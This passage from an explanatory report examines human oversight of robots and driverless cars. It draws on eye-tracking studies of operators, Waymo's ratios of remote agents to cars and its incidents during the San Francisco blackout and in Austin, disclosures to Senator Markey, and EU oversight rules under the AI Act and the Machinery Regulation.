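If a robot spent 10% of the time grasping and grasping drew 20% of the shifts, grasping would score 2. Precise gripper movements and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

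That pattern is a worry for oversight, because a robot that needs help is often standing still. One participant described getting bored when a robot was stuck, then paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. For most of the session, another had trouble working out what the robots were trying to do. A display could mark any robot that has stopped without completing its task, since the robot's picture alone is unlikely to attract attention.

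People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well about which actions drew their attention, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Across all three kinds of scene, agreement was only 0.24, so designers can't assume that a layout tested on kitchen robots will suit a search team.

Attune is a tool for finding out why an operator's gaze moved. After the session, it replays some of the gaze shifts and asks the operator why they left one view and why they went to the other. A language model then groups the answers into patterns, which the operator can correct. The answers are less reliable than the eye tracking. One participant could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or "makes me fake remember". An accident investigator who interviews an operator over a recording could have the same problem.

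The participants also had to talk aloud to the robots, which may have changed where they looked, and they could not intervene. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone missed an important event. They warn that employers could use such detailed records of attention for workplace surveillance, and recommend limits on keeping and sharing them.

### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

According to Waymo, its remote assistants respond when a car sends a request and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. In February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43. The fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty.

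The fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which cites a Semafor report that Waymo aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of agents to cars, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo may need fewer if its cars come to request help less often, but that would be an improvement only if the cars were also right more often.

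An average ratio is also a poor guide to the worst hour, because many cars can need help at once for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some request and wait for an agent's confirmation that it is safe to proceed.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator, the requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and agents took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

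Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it. The count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour as well as those caused by dark signals.

A queue like this builds up quickly. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 140 a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 600 are left waiting, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits more than four minutes. In this invented example, agents could answer every question correctly and still be too late.

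Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks.

In March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. People at the scene could see the problem but still had to wait for the car to be moved. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car. Waymo says the whole episode took under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

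Some of Waymo's US staff can remotely prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at two miles per hour, but they had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

### What companies disclose and what an auditor checked

The base-rate calculation depends on how often people intervene. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need remote assistance.

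Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to ten miles per hour, whereas nearly all the companies stressed that their staff don't drive. Only Waymo used overseas staff, who make up half of its remote assistants and need a local driving licence but not a US one. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for connection delay. May Mobility's average delay was among the shortest, but its worst was half a second each way.

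Markey's office treats frequent requests for help as evidence that the cars are less autonomous than their makers claim. That is a fair criticism of their marketing, but a low number of requests wouldn't prove that a car was safe. A company could halve its requests by letting the software proceed at lower confidence. To judge the oversight, outsiders would also need to know what share of requests agents answered wrongly and how many errors the car made without requesting help.

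Waymo commissioned the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance programme. According to Waymo's announcement, the auditors reviewed training and working practices, observed operations on site for several days, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry consortium's best practice. Such an audit can establish that agents receive proper training and follow procedures. The announcement doesn't mention the agents' display or give an error rate for their answers. A well-run programme could still have a high error rate on hard questions, such as the one in Austin about the school bus.

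### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

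If a robot's laser detects table legs but not tabletops, an operator who understands the robot's limits should know that the laser misses tabletops. A maker could try to meet that requirement with training or a manual and leave the display as it is.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws.

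Working robots are more likely to belong to the second group, but the date may not apply to them directly. The same regulation also amended the EU's Machinery Regulation, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* treats machinery as a special case. The AI Act applies to road vehicles only indirectly, through EU vehicle rules that must take its requirements into account.

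The Machinery Regulation, which was adopted in 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, is more specific about supervision. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The information it sends must give a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning.

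Rules for remote operators of road vehicles vary by country. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, as Markey's office points out. California's utilities regulator collects data on driverless cars that stop for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help, although Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports. A 2021 German law requires a driverless vehicle that can't continue within its normal rules to propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor and send the data needed to assess it.

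None of these rules explicitly requires a display to match the data the robot acts on. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, but it requires accuracy only about where the machine is and what it is doing. A screen could accurately show a warehouse robot's position, speed and path while the robot's laser was missing the crate ahead. The duty to alert the supervisor would be little help, because the robot would not have detected the crate.
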